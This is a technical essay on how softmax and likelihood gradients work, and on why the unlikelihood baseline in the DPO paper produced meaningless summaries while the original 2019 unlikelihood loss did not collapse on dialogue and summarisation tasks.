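# Why unlikelihood training collapses on dialogue and summarisation, and what this shows about minimising likelihood without limits

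## How a language model assigns probability and how training changes it

Unlikelihood training lowers the probability that a language model gives to text its developers do not want. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) proposed it to reduce repetition in models' output, and it did. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared DPO with a baseline also called "Unlikelihood", which uses a different formula. The paper reported that this baseline produced meaningless text on summarisation and dialogue, and attributed the failure to "unconstrained likelihood minimization". Judging that explanation requires knowing how a language model turns scores into probabilities and how a single training step changes them.

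### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows one summary token by token. In it, "Been" is two tokens, "Be" and "en", and "with" is one. A special token marks the end of the text.

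At each position the network computes one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of them. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the logit of token i, then

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

where the sum runs over all tokens j in the vocabulary. Every probability comes out positive and together they add up to one.

Suppose a model is summarising a post about a couple, has written "My girlfriend and I", and has only three possible next tokens, "broke", "moved" and "argued", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax takes the exponentials of the logits (7.39, 2.72 and 1) and divides each by their sum, 11.11, which gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If only the logit of "broke" changes, from 2 to 1, the probabilities become 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16. "Moved" and "argued" both gain probability even though their logits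 stay the same. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would change nothing. Because the probabilities always sum to 1, no token can lose probability without another gaining it.

### The probability of a whole response

A response is a sequence of tokens, and the model predicts each one from the prompt and the tokens before it. The probability of the response is the product of these conditional probabilities. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, write this product out for a prompt x and a response y. Taking logarithms (natural ones, here and below) turns it into a sum:

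log p(y | x) = Σ log p(token t | x and the tokens before t).

The terms are added up and not divided by the length of the response. Standard language-model training often averages over tokens, whereas DPO, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), uses the sum. Long responses therefore have lower log-probabilities than short ones, even when they are just as well written.

Even a fluent summary can have a very low log-probability. In a summary of 60 tokens, perhaps 30 are nearly forced by grammar and get a probability of 0.9 each, which contributes about −3 to the total (in natural logs). Another 20 are reasonable choices among several, at 0.2 each, and contribute −32. The last 10 are names, numbers and unusual phrases, at about 1 in 90 each, and contribute −45. The total is about −80, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.26.

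A fluent summary can have a log-probability of −80, or a probability of roughly 2 × 10⁻³⁵, because the model has to spread its probability over a great many acceptable summaries of the same post. The sensible comparison is with other texts of the same length. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give any 60-token text a log-probability of −649, which is a probability some 247 orders of magnitude lower than the fluent summary's.

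Log-probabilities for real data are on the same scale. In the TL;DR dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, Huang and colleagues found that the summaries human raters preferred had a median length of 32 tokens, and some summaries were as long as 169. At the same average probability per token, those lengths would give log-probabilities of about −43 and −225. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, Sasaki and Sato (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small older model, on dialogue. At the first epoch (one pass through the data), they recorded log-probabilities of −247.2 for preferred responses and −258.9 for dispreferred ones. That difference of 11.7 in log-probability is a factor of about 120,000 in probability.

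### Maximum likelihood and one gradient step

Maximum likelihood training adjusts the network's numerical parameters to make the texts in a dataset as probable as possible. The loss it minimises is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in those texts. During this training, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the dataset text, not from tokens it has generated itself.

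Gradient descent reduces the loss in small steps. Each step computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way:

new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient of the loss.

The learning rate η is a small positive number. A dataset is usually too large to process in full at every step, so each step uses a small batch of examples.

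What does such a step do to the logits? Softmax makes the answer short. The log-probability of a token y is

log p(y) = z(y) − log Σ exp(z(j)).

When log p(y) is differentiated with respect to the logit of token i, the term z(y) contributes 1 if i is y and 0 otherwise, and the logarithm of the sum always contributes −p(i). So **the derivative of log p(y) with respect to a logit is 1 − p(y) for the token y itself and −p(i) for every other token i**. Welleck and colleagues write this standard identity as a vector with 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of the model's probabilities. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, treats the same difference as a force that training exerts on the model's predictions.

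Suppose the dataset continues the sentence above with "moved". The table shows the effect of one step that raises log p("moved"). For simplicity, the logits themselves are the parameters, and the learning rate is 1, which is unrealistically large.

| Next token | Logit | Probability | Derivative of log p("moved") | Logit after the step | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| broke | 2 | 0.665 | −0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
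| moved | 1 | 0.245 | +0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| argued | 0 | 0.090 | −0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

The derivatives always add up to zero. The downward push on each other token equals its current probability, so "broke", the most probable, loses most of what "moved" gains, and "argued" barely changes. The upward push on "moved" is 1 − p("moved"), which shrinks as training succeeds and is only 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. Maximum likelihood training therefore slows down by itself once the model has learned a token.

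Real training differs from the table because it changes the network's parameters, not individual logits, and the same parameters produce the logits for every position in every text. A step on one example therefore alters predictions on others. Ren demonstrates this with handwritten digits. One update on an image of a 4 raised the probability of the label "4" for that image and for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but had almost no effect on the predictions for an image of a 0.

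Much the same happens with language. Ren trained models of between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts with good responses, and tracked the log-probabilities of other possible responses to 500 of those prompts. The responses in the training data became steadily more probable. Rephrasings of them rose at first, because they resemble the training text, and fell later, as probability shifted to the exact wording in the data. Ungrammatical responses fell throughout, although the loss had no term for them. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising the training responses lowered others, and the ungrammatical ones were too unlike the training text to rise with it.

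### Fine-tuning, preference pairs and the reference model

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of general text. Supervised fine-tuning then continues maximum likelihood training on a smaller set of good examples of the task, such as posts paired with human-written summaries. Huang and colleagues used 116,722 such examples for summarisation.

Fine-tuning data contain answers for the model to imitate, while preference data contain comparisons between answers. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one of which a human rater (or sometimes another model) has marked as better. The better response is called preferred or chosen, and the other is called dispreferred or rejected. A dispreferred response is not necessarily bad. In the TL;DR data, both responses are usually readable summaries of the same post, and the rater may have rejected one for leaving out a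 detail. Training that lowers the probability of the rejected summary will also lower the probability of much competent English.

Methods that train on preference pairs usually keep a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally the supervised fine-tuned model. When that model isn't available, for instance because the pairs come from a public dataset generated by someone else's model, Rafailov and colleagues train a substitute by maximum likelihood on the preferred responses, to bring the reference closer to the model that generated the data. DPO's loss compares the current model with the reference on both responses in a pair.

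The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far the current model has moved from the reference. For a given prompt, let the current model write many responses, compute for each one

log p(response under the current model) − log p(response under the reference model),

and take the average. The result is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. For the three-token example, the divergence of the probabilities after the step from those before it is about 0.22. Because the average runs over what the current model writes, responses that it hardly ever produces count for almost nothing, however much their probabilities have changed.

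Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older approach that DPO simplifies, uses this divergence as a penalty. A separate reward model learns from preference pairs to score responses, and the language model trains to maximise its score minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the reference. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the language model near text that the reward model scores accurately, and preserves variety, because the model might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring answer.

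### How text comes out, and where training text comes from

A decoding rule turns the softmax probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every position. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is by dividing all logits before softmax is applied. At a temperature of 0.7, which Huang and colleagues used when sampling summaries during reinforcement learning, the original probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 become 0.77, 0.19 and 0.04. Temperatures above 1 flatten the distribution, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding. The decoding rule affects how visible a change in the model is. If probability drifts into thousands of rare tokens, the output of greedy decoding may not change for a while, whereas sampling at temperature 1 will pick some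 of those tokens.

Training text can be on-policy or off-policy ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training). On-policy text is text the current model has just sampled, while off-policy text comes from a fixed dataset or another model. Supervised fine-tuning is off-policy, and so is DPO in its usual form, which uses pairs collected beforehand. The TL;DR pairs mix text from different sources. Huang and colleagues counted 47 different pairings of sources in the training portion and 241 in the validation portion. Even a dataset sampled from the starting model is on-policy only at first, because each training step changes the model. The distinction matters particularly for negative examples, because an on-policy one is something the model is currently likely to produce, while an off-policy one may be something it would almost never have produced.

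Text is off the data distribution if it is improbable compared with text of similar length from the training data and from the starting model. A very negative log-probability alone doesn't show this, because even a good summary can have a log-probability of −80. Training can unintentionally make off-distribution text more likely. The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to one, so if both responses in a preference pair become less likely, something else must become more likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) notes that this may be off-distribution text.

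Such text may be gibberish. In two of their reinforcement learning runs with a one-billion-parameter model, Huang and colleagues measured KL divergences from the reference of around 50 and 85. A divergence of 50 means that the trained model assigned its own summaries a log-probability that was, on average, 50 higher than the reference did. These runs succeeded by the training objective, since they earned more reward even after the penalty. But GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the model had started running whole sentences together without spaces.

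Text that is off the data distribution can be gibberish, but it can also be fluent. A well-written recipe for onion soup is off the distribution as a summary of a post about a break-up, and a grammar test would not catch it. Gibberish is improbable at nearly every token, whereas the recipe is improbable mostly at the start, because once the model has written "Slice four onions" the rest is fairly probable. Knowing that a model has left the data distribution therefore does not establish whether its output has become meaningless.

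The training described so far raises the probability of text, and lowering it requires little change. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats lowering a response's probability as ordinary gradient descent with a negative learning rate, which is equivalent to keeping the rate positive and flipping the sign of the objective. This would reverse the sign of every derivative in the table above.

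## The original unlikelihood loss and its results on text, dialogue and summaries

Welleck and colleagues introduced the unlikelihood loss in 2019 to stop models trained by maximum likelihood alone from repeating themselves. The loss raises log(1 − p), the log-probability that the model will produce something other than the unwanted token, rather than lowering log p directly.

### The repetition problem

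Welleck and colleagues trained a Transformer (the standard network design for language models) on Wikipedia text and had it continue passages by greedy decoding. After a passage about the languages in a song's lyrics, it listed a few languages and then repeated "Portuguese" until the text ended. On average, 43% of the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

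The model's predictions of single words had the same fault. Its most probable next word had already occurred in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word. Its top predictions also used only 11,600 different words, while the human text used 18,900.

Sampling's random draws break up many of these loops, but they don't change the model's probabilities. Welleck and colleagues wanted to change those probabilities. They argued that maximum likelihood was a primary cause of the repetition, since changing the loss reduced it. Other researchers had blamed the Transformer design or some property of human language.

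### The loss

At each position t in a text, the method needs a set C of negative candidates, which are the tokens that training should make less likely there. The unlikelihood loss at that position is

−Σ log(1 − p(c | the tokens before t)),

where the sum runs over the candidates c in C. A candidate with a probability of 0.9 contributes 2.30 to the loss, one at 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one at 0.01 contributes 0.01. The loss reaches zero when every candidate has a probability of zero, and it can go no lower.

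In the token-level form, Welleck and colleagues add this to the ordinary likelihood loss with a weight α:

loss at t = −log p(correct token) − α Σ log(1 − p(c)).

The candidates are all the earlier words in the text except the correct next word. This set requires no labelling and includes every word the model could wrongly repeat, but it also includes many harmless words. For example, once "the" has appeared, it is a candidate at every later position where the correct word is something else.

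The sequence-level form takes its negative examples from text the model has just generated, so they are on-policy. Starting from 50 words of a real article, the model continues greedily for 100 words. Wherever a word in the continuation belongs to an n-gram that has already occurred, that word becomes the only negative candidate at its position. Generated text has no correct next word, so these updates contain no likelihood term. To compensate, each update has an even chance of using the sequence-level loss or the model's original training loss.

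### The gradient and the tokens it raises

Let q be the probability of a single negative candidate. By the chain rule, the derivative of log(1 − q) is −q with respect to the candidate's own logit, and p(i) × q/(1 − q) with respect to the logit of any other token i. Training therefore lowers the candidate's logit with a gradient equal in size to its probability, so the effect weakens as the candidate becomes less likely. It raises the logits of all other tokens in proportion to their current probabilities.

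The likelihood term pushes every token except the correct one down by p(i). For a token that is neither correct nor a candidate, the two terms together give

−p(i) × (1 − α q/(1 − q)).

This changes sign when q passes 1/(1 + α). Welleck and colleagues note that at α = 1, the combined loss raises the logits of these other tokens whenever the candidate has more than half the probability.

The couple example from the previous section is such a case. Suppose "broke" has already appeared in the text and is the only negative candidate, and the correct next word is "moved". With α = 1 and a learning rate of 1, one step has the following effect (figures rounded).

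| Next token | Probability | Push from likelihood | Push from unlikelihood | Combined push | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| broke (candidate) | 0.665 | −0.665 | −0.665 | −1.330 | 0.157 |
| moved (correct) | 0.245 | +0.755 | +0.486 | +1.242 | 0.755 |
| argued | 0.090 | −0.090 | +0.179 | +0.089 | 0.088 |

The logit of "argued" goes up although nothing in the data supports the word. Its probability still falls slightly, because the logit of "moved" rises much more. After this step the probability of "broke" is well below one half, and from then on the combined loss pushes "argued" down again.

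In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) criticised the unlikelihood loss mainly for promoting irrelevant tokens in this way. They also showed that with several candidates, the loss can raise a token that it is supposed to lower. If "argued" has also appeared earlier and is a candidate, the unlikelihood term on its own pushes its logit *up* by 0.089, because the large push against "broke" also raises "argued". The likelihood term pushes the logit down by 0.090, so the two nearly cancel and it barely changes.

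The criticism is mathematically correct, but it describes the unlikelihood term in isolation. When the likelihood term acts at the same position, tokens that are neither the target nor candidates gain probability only while the candidates hold a large share of it. The sequence-level updates have no likelihood term to offset them, so each one raises the probability of every token other than the candidate, including tokens that make no sense in the context.

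### Results on Wikipedia text

Welleck and colleagues tested the loss on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They trained a 16-layer Transformer for up to 150,000 updates with either the likelihood loss or the token-level unlikelihood loss, then fine-tuned both models for 1,500 updates with the sequence-level loss. They measured repetition by the share of 4-grams in a continuation that were duplicates, and general quality by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token on human text. A perplexity of 25 means the model predicts each word as well as if it had narrowed the choice to 25 equally likely options, so lower is better.

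The results below are from the September 2019 version of the paper. Welleck and colleagues published the final version, with the same measurements of the repetition problem, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020. Beam search, in the third column, is a decoding rule that keeps several partial texts at once (here ten) to search for a continuation with high total probability.

| Training | 4-gram repetition, greedy | 4-gram repetition, beam search | Perplexity |
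|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | .442 | .523 | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | .283 | .336 | 26.91 |
| Likelihood, then sequence-level | .137 | .019 | 25.42 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | .058 | .013 | 26.72 |
| Human text | .006 | .006 | – |

The model trained with both forms of the loss came close to the human rate of repetition. Its perplexity rose from 25.64 to 26.72, so it gave each word of human text a probability about 4% lower on average. The token-level loss, which penalises long lists of harmless candidates, caused all of this rise. Sequence-level fine-tuning alone lowered perplexity slightly.

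Crowdworkers compared pairs of continuations and chose the more natural one. They preferred the model with both forms to the likelihood-only model in 41 of 50 comparisons, but preferred the human original to the model with both forms in 46 of 72. The token-level form alone won only 17 of 30 comparisons against the likelihood-only model, which is not statistically significant. Repetition scores alone were not enough to judge the quality of the new text, because a string of random words also contains no repeats.

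Welleck and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, GPT-2 Medium, with the sequence-level loss for 10,000 updates. Its 4-gram repetition fell from .506 to .042, and its perplexity improved from 20.75 to 18.49 as it adapted to Wikipedia. Fine-tuning by likelihood alone lowered perplexity further, to 15.82, and the gap between the two methods was larger than in the main experiment.

A side experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing for collapse. Instead of repeated words, the sequence-level loss penalised words chosen at random from the model's own continuations. With 10% of the words penalised, greedy repetition on the validation texts fell from .429 to .253 and perplexity barely changed. With 90%, the loss penalised nearly everything the model wrote, good or bad. Perplexity rose only from 24.59 to 26.52, but greedy repetition went back up to .434 and the number of different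 words in the greedy output halved, from 10,600 to 5,300. With beam search, the same model repeated itself less than before and used more different words. Welleck and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy. The run lasted only 1,500 updates, of which about half penalised anything, so a longer run might have ended differently. The experiment also included no human ratings.

### When the loss did produce garbled text

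Jiang and colleagues repeated the Wikitext-103 experiment with GPT-2 small, training for 48,500 steps with the token-level loss and then 1,500 with the sequence-level loss. At a learning rate of 0.00001, which they used for all their other methods, the model wrote ungrammatical strings. One continuation begins as ordinary prose about a marine animal and turns into "bedsheet moult white bedt sun bedt diligenter". Another starts with a poet in mourning and ends up repeating "blind" several times in a row. To get normal text from this method, they had to cut the learning rate to a tenth of that value.

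The garbled model had lower repetition rates than the one they kept, so anyone tuning the method by repetition score would have picked the garbled one.

To investigate the cause, Jiang and colleagues averaged the probabilities that the model gave to its own words over ten continuations. Even the model trained at the lower learning rate grew uncertain towards the end of a text, where each word it chose was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. They attributed this to the loss, which penalises repeats without indicating what should replace them, because repeats are most common late in a text. That explanation fits the gradient of the sequence-level updates, which raises the probability of every alternative at once, sensible or not. Ten continuations are weak evidence, though, and the learning rate clearly mattered a great deal, since the same loss did no such damage at a tenth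 of the rate.

Jiang and colleagues' remedy, contrastive token learning, compares the logits of the negative tokens with the logit of the correct token and leaves the logits of all other, irrelevant tokens alone. With greedy decoding, it reduced 4-gram repetition to 0.8%, compared with 50.9% for the likelihood baseline, 33.9% for token-level unlikelihood and 14.4% for the model with both forms of unlikelihood. Leaving irrelevant tokens alone cannot account for most of this improvement, which weakens the result as support for the criticism about those tokens. Noise-contrastive estimation, an older technique that they adapted to tokens, also leaves irrelevant tokens alone, but it only reduced repetition to 31.8% in the same test. Jiang and colleagues credit the direct comparison between correct and negative tokens.

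Human judges also found a smaller difference between the two models than the repetition rates suggest. After Jiang and colleagues had removed highly repetitive texts, judges preferred the Jiang method in 48% of pairs and the unlikelihood model trained at the lower rate in 43%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Dialogue

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended the loss from Wikipedia text to dialogue in *Don’t Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. They gave each candidate token its own weight β, so that training could penalise some tokens more than others, and always combined this loss with the likelihood loss. Their base model had been trained on about 2.2 billion examples of Reddit discussions.

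In one set of experiments, each run penalised n-grams that recurred within the model's reply, n-grams copied from the conversation so far, or both. The three datasets were ConvAI2 (small talk between people with assigned personalities), Wizard of Wikipedia (conversations that draw on encyclopedia passages) and ELI5 (long answers to questions). The table compares the likelihood baseline with the runs that penalised repeats within a reply. F1 measures word overlap with the human reply.

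| Dataset | Training | Repeats within a reply | F1 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvAI2 | Likelihood | .021 | .199 | 11.4 |
| ConvAI2 | With unlikelihood | .0005 | .203 | 11.4 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Likelihood | .014 | .368 | 8.3 |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | With unlikelihood | .001 | .371 | 8.3 |
| ELI5 | Likelihood | .617 | .130 | 21.0 |
| ELI5 | With unlikelihood | .055 | .183 | 21.4 |

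The baseline's long answers on ELI5 consisted mostly of repeats. The unlikelihood loss removed nine-tenths of them, and the overlap with human answers rose. In 150 paired comparisons, human judges chose the new answers significantly more often than the baseline's. On Wizard of Wikipedia, penalising copies from the context cut copying from .441 to .229, but F1 fell from .368 to .346 and repeats within a reply rose from .014 to .037. Copying from the supplied passage is often correct in that task.

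Another experiment dealt with the overuse of common words. Here every token of the model's own reply was a candidate, with a weight that depended on how much more often the model used the word than people do:

β = (model's frequency) × log(model's frequency / human frequency).

Words that the model did not overuse got no penalty. Li and colleagues raised α from 1 to 1,000, but α is multiplied by β, which is small. A word that makes up 5% of the model's output and 4% of human text has a β of about 0.011, so at α = 1,000 its total weight is around 11.

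At that setting, the most frequent class of words fell from 49.1% of the output to 39.9%, almost the same as the human share of 40%. F1 fell from .199 to .174, and perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4, the largest rise among the vocabulary runs. The model therefore gave each token of human dialogue a probability about a fifth lower on average, but it still predicted human dialogue fairly well. Judges who read whole conversations preferred the models with α at 10 and at 100 to the baseline.

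The contradiction experiment is the closest of these to training on preference pairs. Li and colleagues took pairs of sentences from a dataset that labels whether the second sentence follows from the first, is neutral to it or contradicts it. Crowdworkers had tagged each sentence with the fact it states, and the dataset's makers inferred the labels from those facts. The likelihood loss raised the probability of consistent replies, and the unlikelihood loss penalised *every token* of about 110,000 contradicting replies in the training set. The negative examples were therefore complete off-policy responses, written in fluent English but not by the model itself.

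| Perplexity of | Likelihood | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicting replies | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Replies that follow from the premise | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Replies that follow only by their labelled facts | 17.5 | 26.6 |
| Neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Ordinary ConvAI2 dialogue | 11.4 | 11.9 |

Each token of a contradicting reply became about 20 times less probable on average, which makes a ten-token sentence around 10 trillion times less probable. The probability of ordinary dialogue hardly changed. However, good replies whose consistency rested only on matching facts also became less probable, and their perplexity rose from 17.5 to 26.6. In a harder version of the task with full conversations, the perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, while both types of acceptable reply became more probable.

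The model had also learned to use the context. Training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker liked sport but disliked running, and lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when the speaker liked running. If training had only suppressed the words, both perplexities would have risen.

Li and colleagues evaluated this model by the probabilities it gave to existing sentences and collected no human ratings of its conversations. Perplexity on human text is a fair check of a model's overall quality, but it tests each prediction only when the preceding text is human-written. The garbled Wikipedia continuations started well and went wrong later, after the model had been predicting from its own output for a while. The dialogue model could in principle fail in the same way with little change in perplexity.

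Jiang and colleagues applied both forms of the loss to BlenderBot, a chatbot with 400 million parameters, to reduce repetition. The share of repeated 4-grams in its replies fell from 6.6% to 0.3%, and perplexity rose from 13.26 to 13.93. The replies they printed are rather dull and sometimes attribute statements to the wrong speaker, but they are normal English, for instance "I love rock music. I also love folk music."

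### Summaries

In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) tested unlikelihood training on summarisation as one of the baselines for their own contrastive method, which aimed to stop summarisers from inventing facts. The unlikelihood loss penalised every token of an unfaithful summary and had the same weight as the likelihood loss on the human-written reference. Much of the penalised text was correct. In one example, the false summary differs from the reference only in the name of the place where someone found an emaciated owl, so training both rewards and penalises the remaining words.

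Cao and Wang fine-tuned the pretrained models BART and PEGASUS on the news datasets XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, using seven sources of unfaithful summaries. The table gives the XSum results. QuestEval, their main measure of factual consistency, generates questions from the article and the summary and checks whether the questions from each can be answered using the other. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the reference summary.

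| Source of unfaithful summaries | BART: QuestEval | BART: ROUGE-L | PEGASUS: QuestEval | PEGASUS: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (likelihood only) | 33.09 | 37.14 | 32.50 | 39.07 |
| Names swapped with others in the article | 32.90 | 34.96 | 32.88 | 37.91 |
| Names blanked out and refilled | 33.21 | 33.89 | 33.04 | 37.51 |
| Related phrases blanked out and refilled | 33.18 | 34.56 | 33.08 | 38.05 |
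| Summary rewritten from a name onwards | 32.41 | 37.08 | 32.89 | 38.47 |
| Summary rewritten from a related phrase onwards | 30.86 | 37.18 | 32.91 | 38.46 |
| Negatives built for another factuality measure | 32.93 | 33.96 | 32.79 | 38.46 |
| Summarisers' own low-confidence output | 32.01 | 32.04 | 31.66 | 34.03 |

With PEGASUS, six of the seven variants improved factual consistency but slightly reduced overlap. With BART, only two variants improved consistency. On CNN/Daily Mail, the loss raised scores on QuestEval, an automatic measure of factuality, in all seven cases with PEGASUS, but mostly left them unchanged with BART. One BART variant there lost 17 points on FactCC, another automatic measure, which Cao and Wang found to correlate less well with actual errors than QuestEval did.

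The largest drop in overlap, about five points of ROUGE-L for both models, came when the negatives were summaries generated by fine-tuned summarisers. Cao and Wang selected summaries with low confidence in a name or number, but the loss penalised every token in them, so training discouraged the kind of summary the models normally write. A ROUGE-L of 32 is poor for this task but does not indicate gibberish, since a summariser that other researchers had trained by likelihood alone, on examples filtered for errors, scored 30.35 in the same comparison.

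For human ratings, Cao and Wang compared the BART variant with refilled names to the likelihood-only model on 100 articles from each dataset. On XSum, raters found the variant's summaries more factual in 26% of cases, less factual in 12%, and equal in the rest. They found them more informative in 6% of cases and less informative in 13%. On CNN/Daily Mail, raters preferred the variant's summaries more often than the baseline's for both factuality and informativeness. The variant's summaries are very unlikely to have been meaningless, since raters judged most of them equal in quality to the baseline's. However, this was one of the better variants by QuestEval, and nobody rated the summaries from the variant that lost five points of ROUGE-L.

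No collapse was reported in these dialogue and summary experiments with the 2019 loss, even when it penalised every token of a fluent response. The loss sometimes reduced accuracy, variety or overlap with human text. The one clear failure was on Wikipedia text, with a learning rate that was too high. All these experiments also trained on good text by maximum likelihood, so they don't show what the loss would do alone. But that training can't fully explain why the results were better than those of the baseline in the DPO paper, which also raised the probability of good responses.

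## The collapse reported on summarisation and dialogue

There is little published evidence that the DPO paper's unlikelihood baseline collapses on summarisation and dialogue, and the baseline ran on a third task without reported problems.

### The baseline and the loss it is named after

Rafailov and colleagues describe the baseline in words. In the main text, it maximises the *probability* of the preferred response and minimises the probability of the dispreferred one, with an optional coefficient α between 0 and 1 on the second part. In the appendix, the same two quantities are *log*-probabilities. The appendix wording amounts to minimising

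loss = −log p(preferred | prompt) + α log p(dispreferred | prompt).

The paper prints code for the DPO loss but not for the baseline, so this formula is a reconstruction. It is a fairly safe one, because the main-text wording, taken literally, uses p instead of log p and would hardly train the model. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, and a 60-token summary with a log-probability of −80 has a p of about 10⁻³⁵, so the gradient would be too small to have caused the collapse. The log version also fits two other remarks in the paper. The introduction mentions a "naive probability ratio objective", and log p(preferred) − log p(dispreferred) is the logarithm of such a ratio. The section that derives DPO mentions a version of the method without its per-example weight, and removing that weight leaves this formula with α = 1.

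Rafailov and colleagues cite *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* as the source of the baseline, but that paper uses a different loss. Welleck and colleagues raise log(1 − p) for each unwanted token, whereas the baseline lowers log p. If training cuts the probability of one token in a dispreferred summary from 0.02 to 0.002, Welleck and colleagues' 2019 loss falls by 0.018. The baseline's loss, at α = 1, falls by 2.30, the same amount as in the earlier cut from 0.2 to 0.02.

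The baseline also penalises every token of the dispreferred response, not only repeated words. This difference probably matters less, since Li and colleagues, and Cao and Wang, had already applied the 2019 formula to every token of whole responses without reporting a collapse. The baseline cannot have applied the 2019 formula to the response as a single unit, log(1 − p(dispreferred | prompt)), because with p near 10⁻³⁵ that term would have had no effect.

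At α = 0, the formula reduces to ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues ran this as a separate baseline, "Preferred-FT". On summaries, it did not improve significantly on the starting model, but they report no damage. If the other settings were the same, the collapse must have come from the second term.

### The sentiment task

The baseline did run on one of the paper's three tasks, continuing IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. The model was GPT-2-large, with 774 million parameters, fine-tuned on IMDb reviews. Each prompt was the first 2 to 8 tokens of a review. The fine-tuned model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 prompts, and a sentiment classifier compared them in pairs, which gave six pairs per prompt and about 150,000 in total. Rafailov and colleagues later used the same classifier as the reward when they evaluated every method.

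They trained the baseline with α at 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward on test prompts and the KL divergence from the reference model, then plotted one against the other. DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence, but the baseline did well enough to be included in the plot.

The plot can't establish much more than that. The classifier measures how positive a text is, so it might well give a high score to a string of praise words. The divergence would reflect such a change but wouldn't show whether the text still made sense. The paper prints none of the baseline's reviews. Rafailov and colleagues continued each run "until convergence", but this loss has no minimum for any α above zero, so it isn't clear what convergence meant for these four runs.

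The way the pairs were built also softened the downward push. Each continuation appears in three of the six pairs, and it can be preferred in one and dispreferred in another. At the start of training, the net push on a continuation is the number of times it is preferred minus α times the number of times it is dispreferred.

| Continuation | Times preferred | Times dispreferred | Net push, α = 1 | Net push, α = 0.5 | Net push, α = 0.05 |
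|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive | 3 | 0 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Second | 2 | 1 | +1 | +1.5 | +1.95 |
| Third | 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | +0.90 |
| Least positive | 0 | 3 | −3 | −1.5 | −0.15 |

At α = 0.05, training raises the likelihood of three of the model's own four continuations and barely lowers that of the fourth. This is close to fine-tuning the model on its own writing, which should do little harm. Only the run at α = 1 gave as much weight to lowering likelihood as to raising it. The four successful IMDb runs are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the baseline is safe on easy tasks.

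### The two printed summaries

The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and answering single queries from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains 170,000 dialogues between a person and an automated assistant. Rafailov and colleagues left the unlikelihood baseline out of both comparisons, saying it "produces generally meaningless responses". As evidence, they print two summaries sampled at temperature 1.0.

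In the first post, a man complains that the woman he has been seeing for a month did not answer his texts while she spent the day with a friend. The model's summary is the word "girl" followed by about a hundred repetitions of "when", with "UB" attached to a few of the last ones. The second post is about accidentally kicking an old woman at a funeral. Its summary begins "when an old woman was tripping the" and then only repeats "when".

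Both samples plainly show a collapse. Each starts with words that suit the post, so the prompt still influenced what the model wrote, but the text fails after one word in the first and after seven in the second. The summaries are also far too long. Huang and colleagues found a median of 32 tokens for preferred summaries in this dataset, while these run past 100, so the model was also failing to end its text.

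A model sampled at temperature 1.0 must give "when" a probability of about 0.97 at each step to have even a 5% chance of producing it a hundred times in a row. Training had therefore concentrated nearly all the probability on one word instead of scattering it over the vocabulary. The reasons depend on how softmax redistributes the probability a token loses. Greedy decoding wouldn't have helped, since it would also have picked "when" once the repetition had begun.

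The repetition problem produces loops mostly under greedy decoding. The DPO paper contains a mild case, in which a model trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for human feedback, was decoded at temperature 0 and wrote a sensible summary that ends in a long row of full stops. The unlikelihood model kept repeating "when" even under random sampling, so its collapse is much more severe than the repetition problem.

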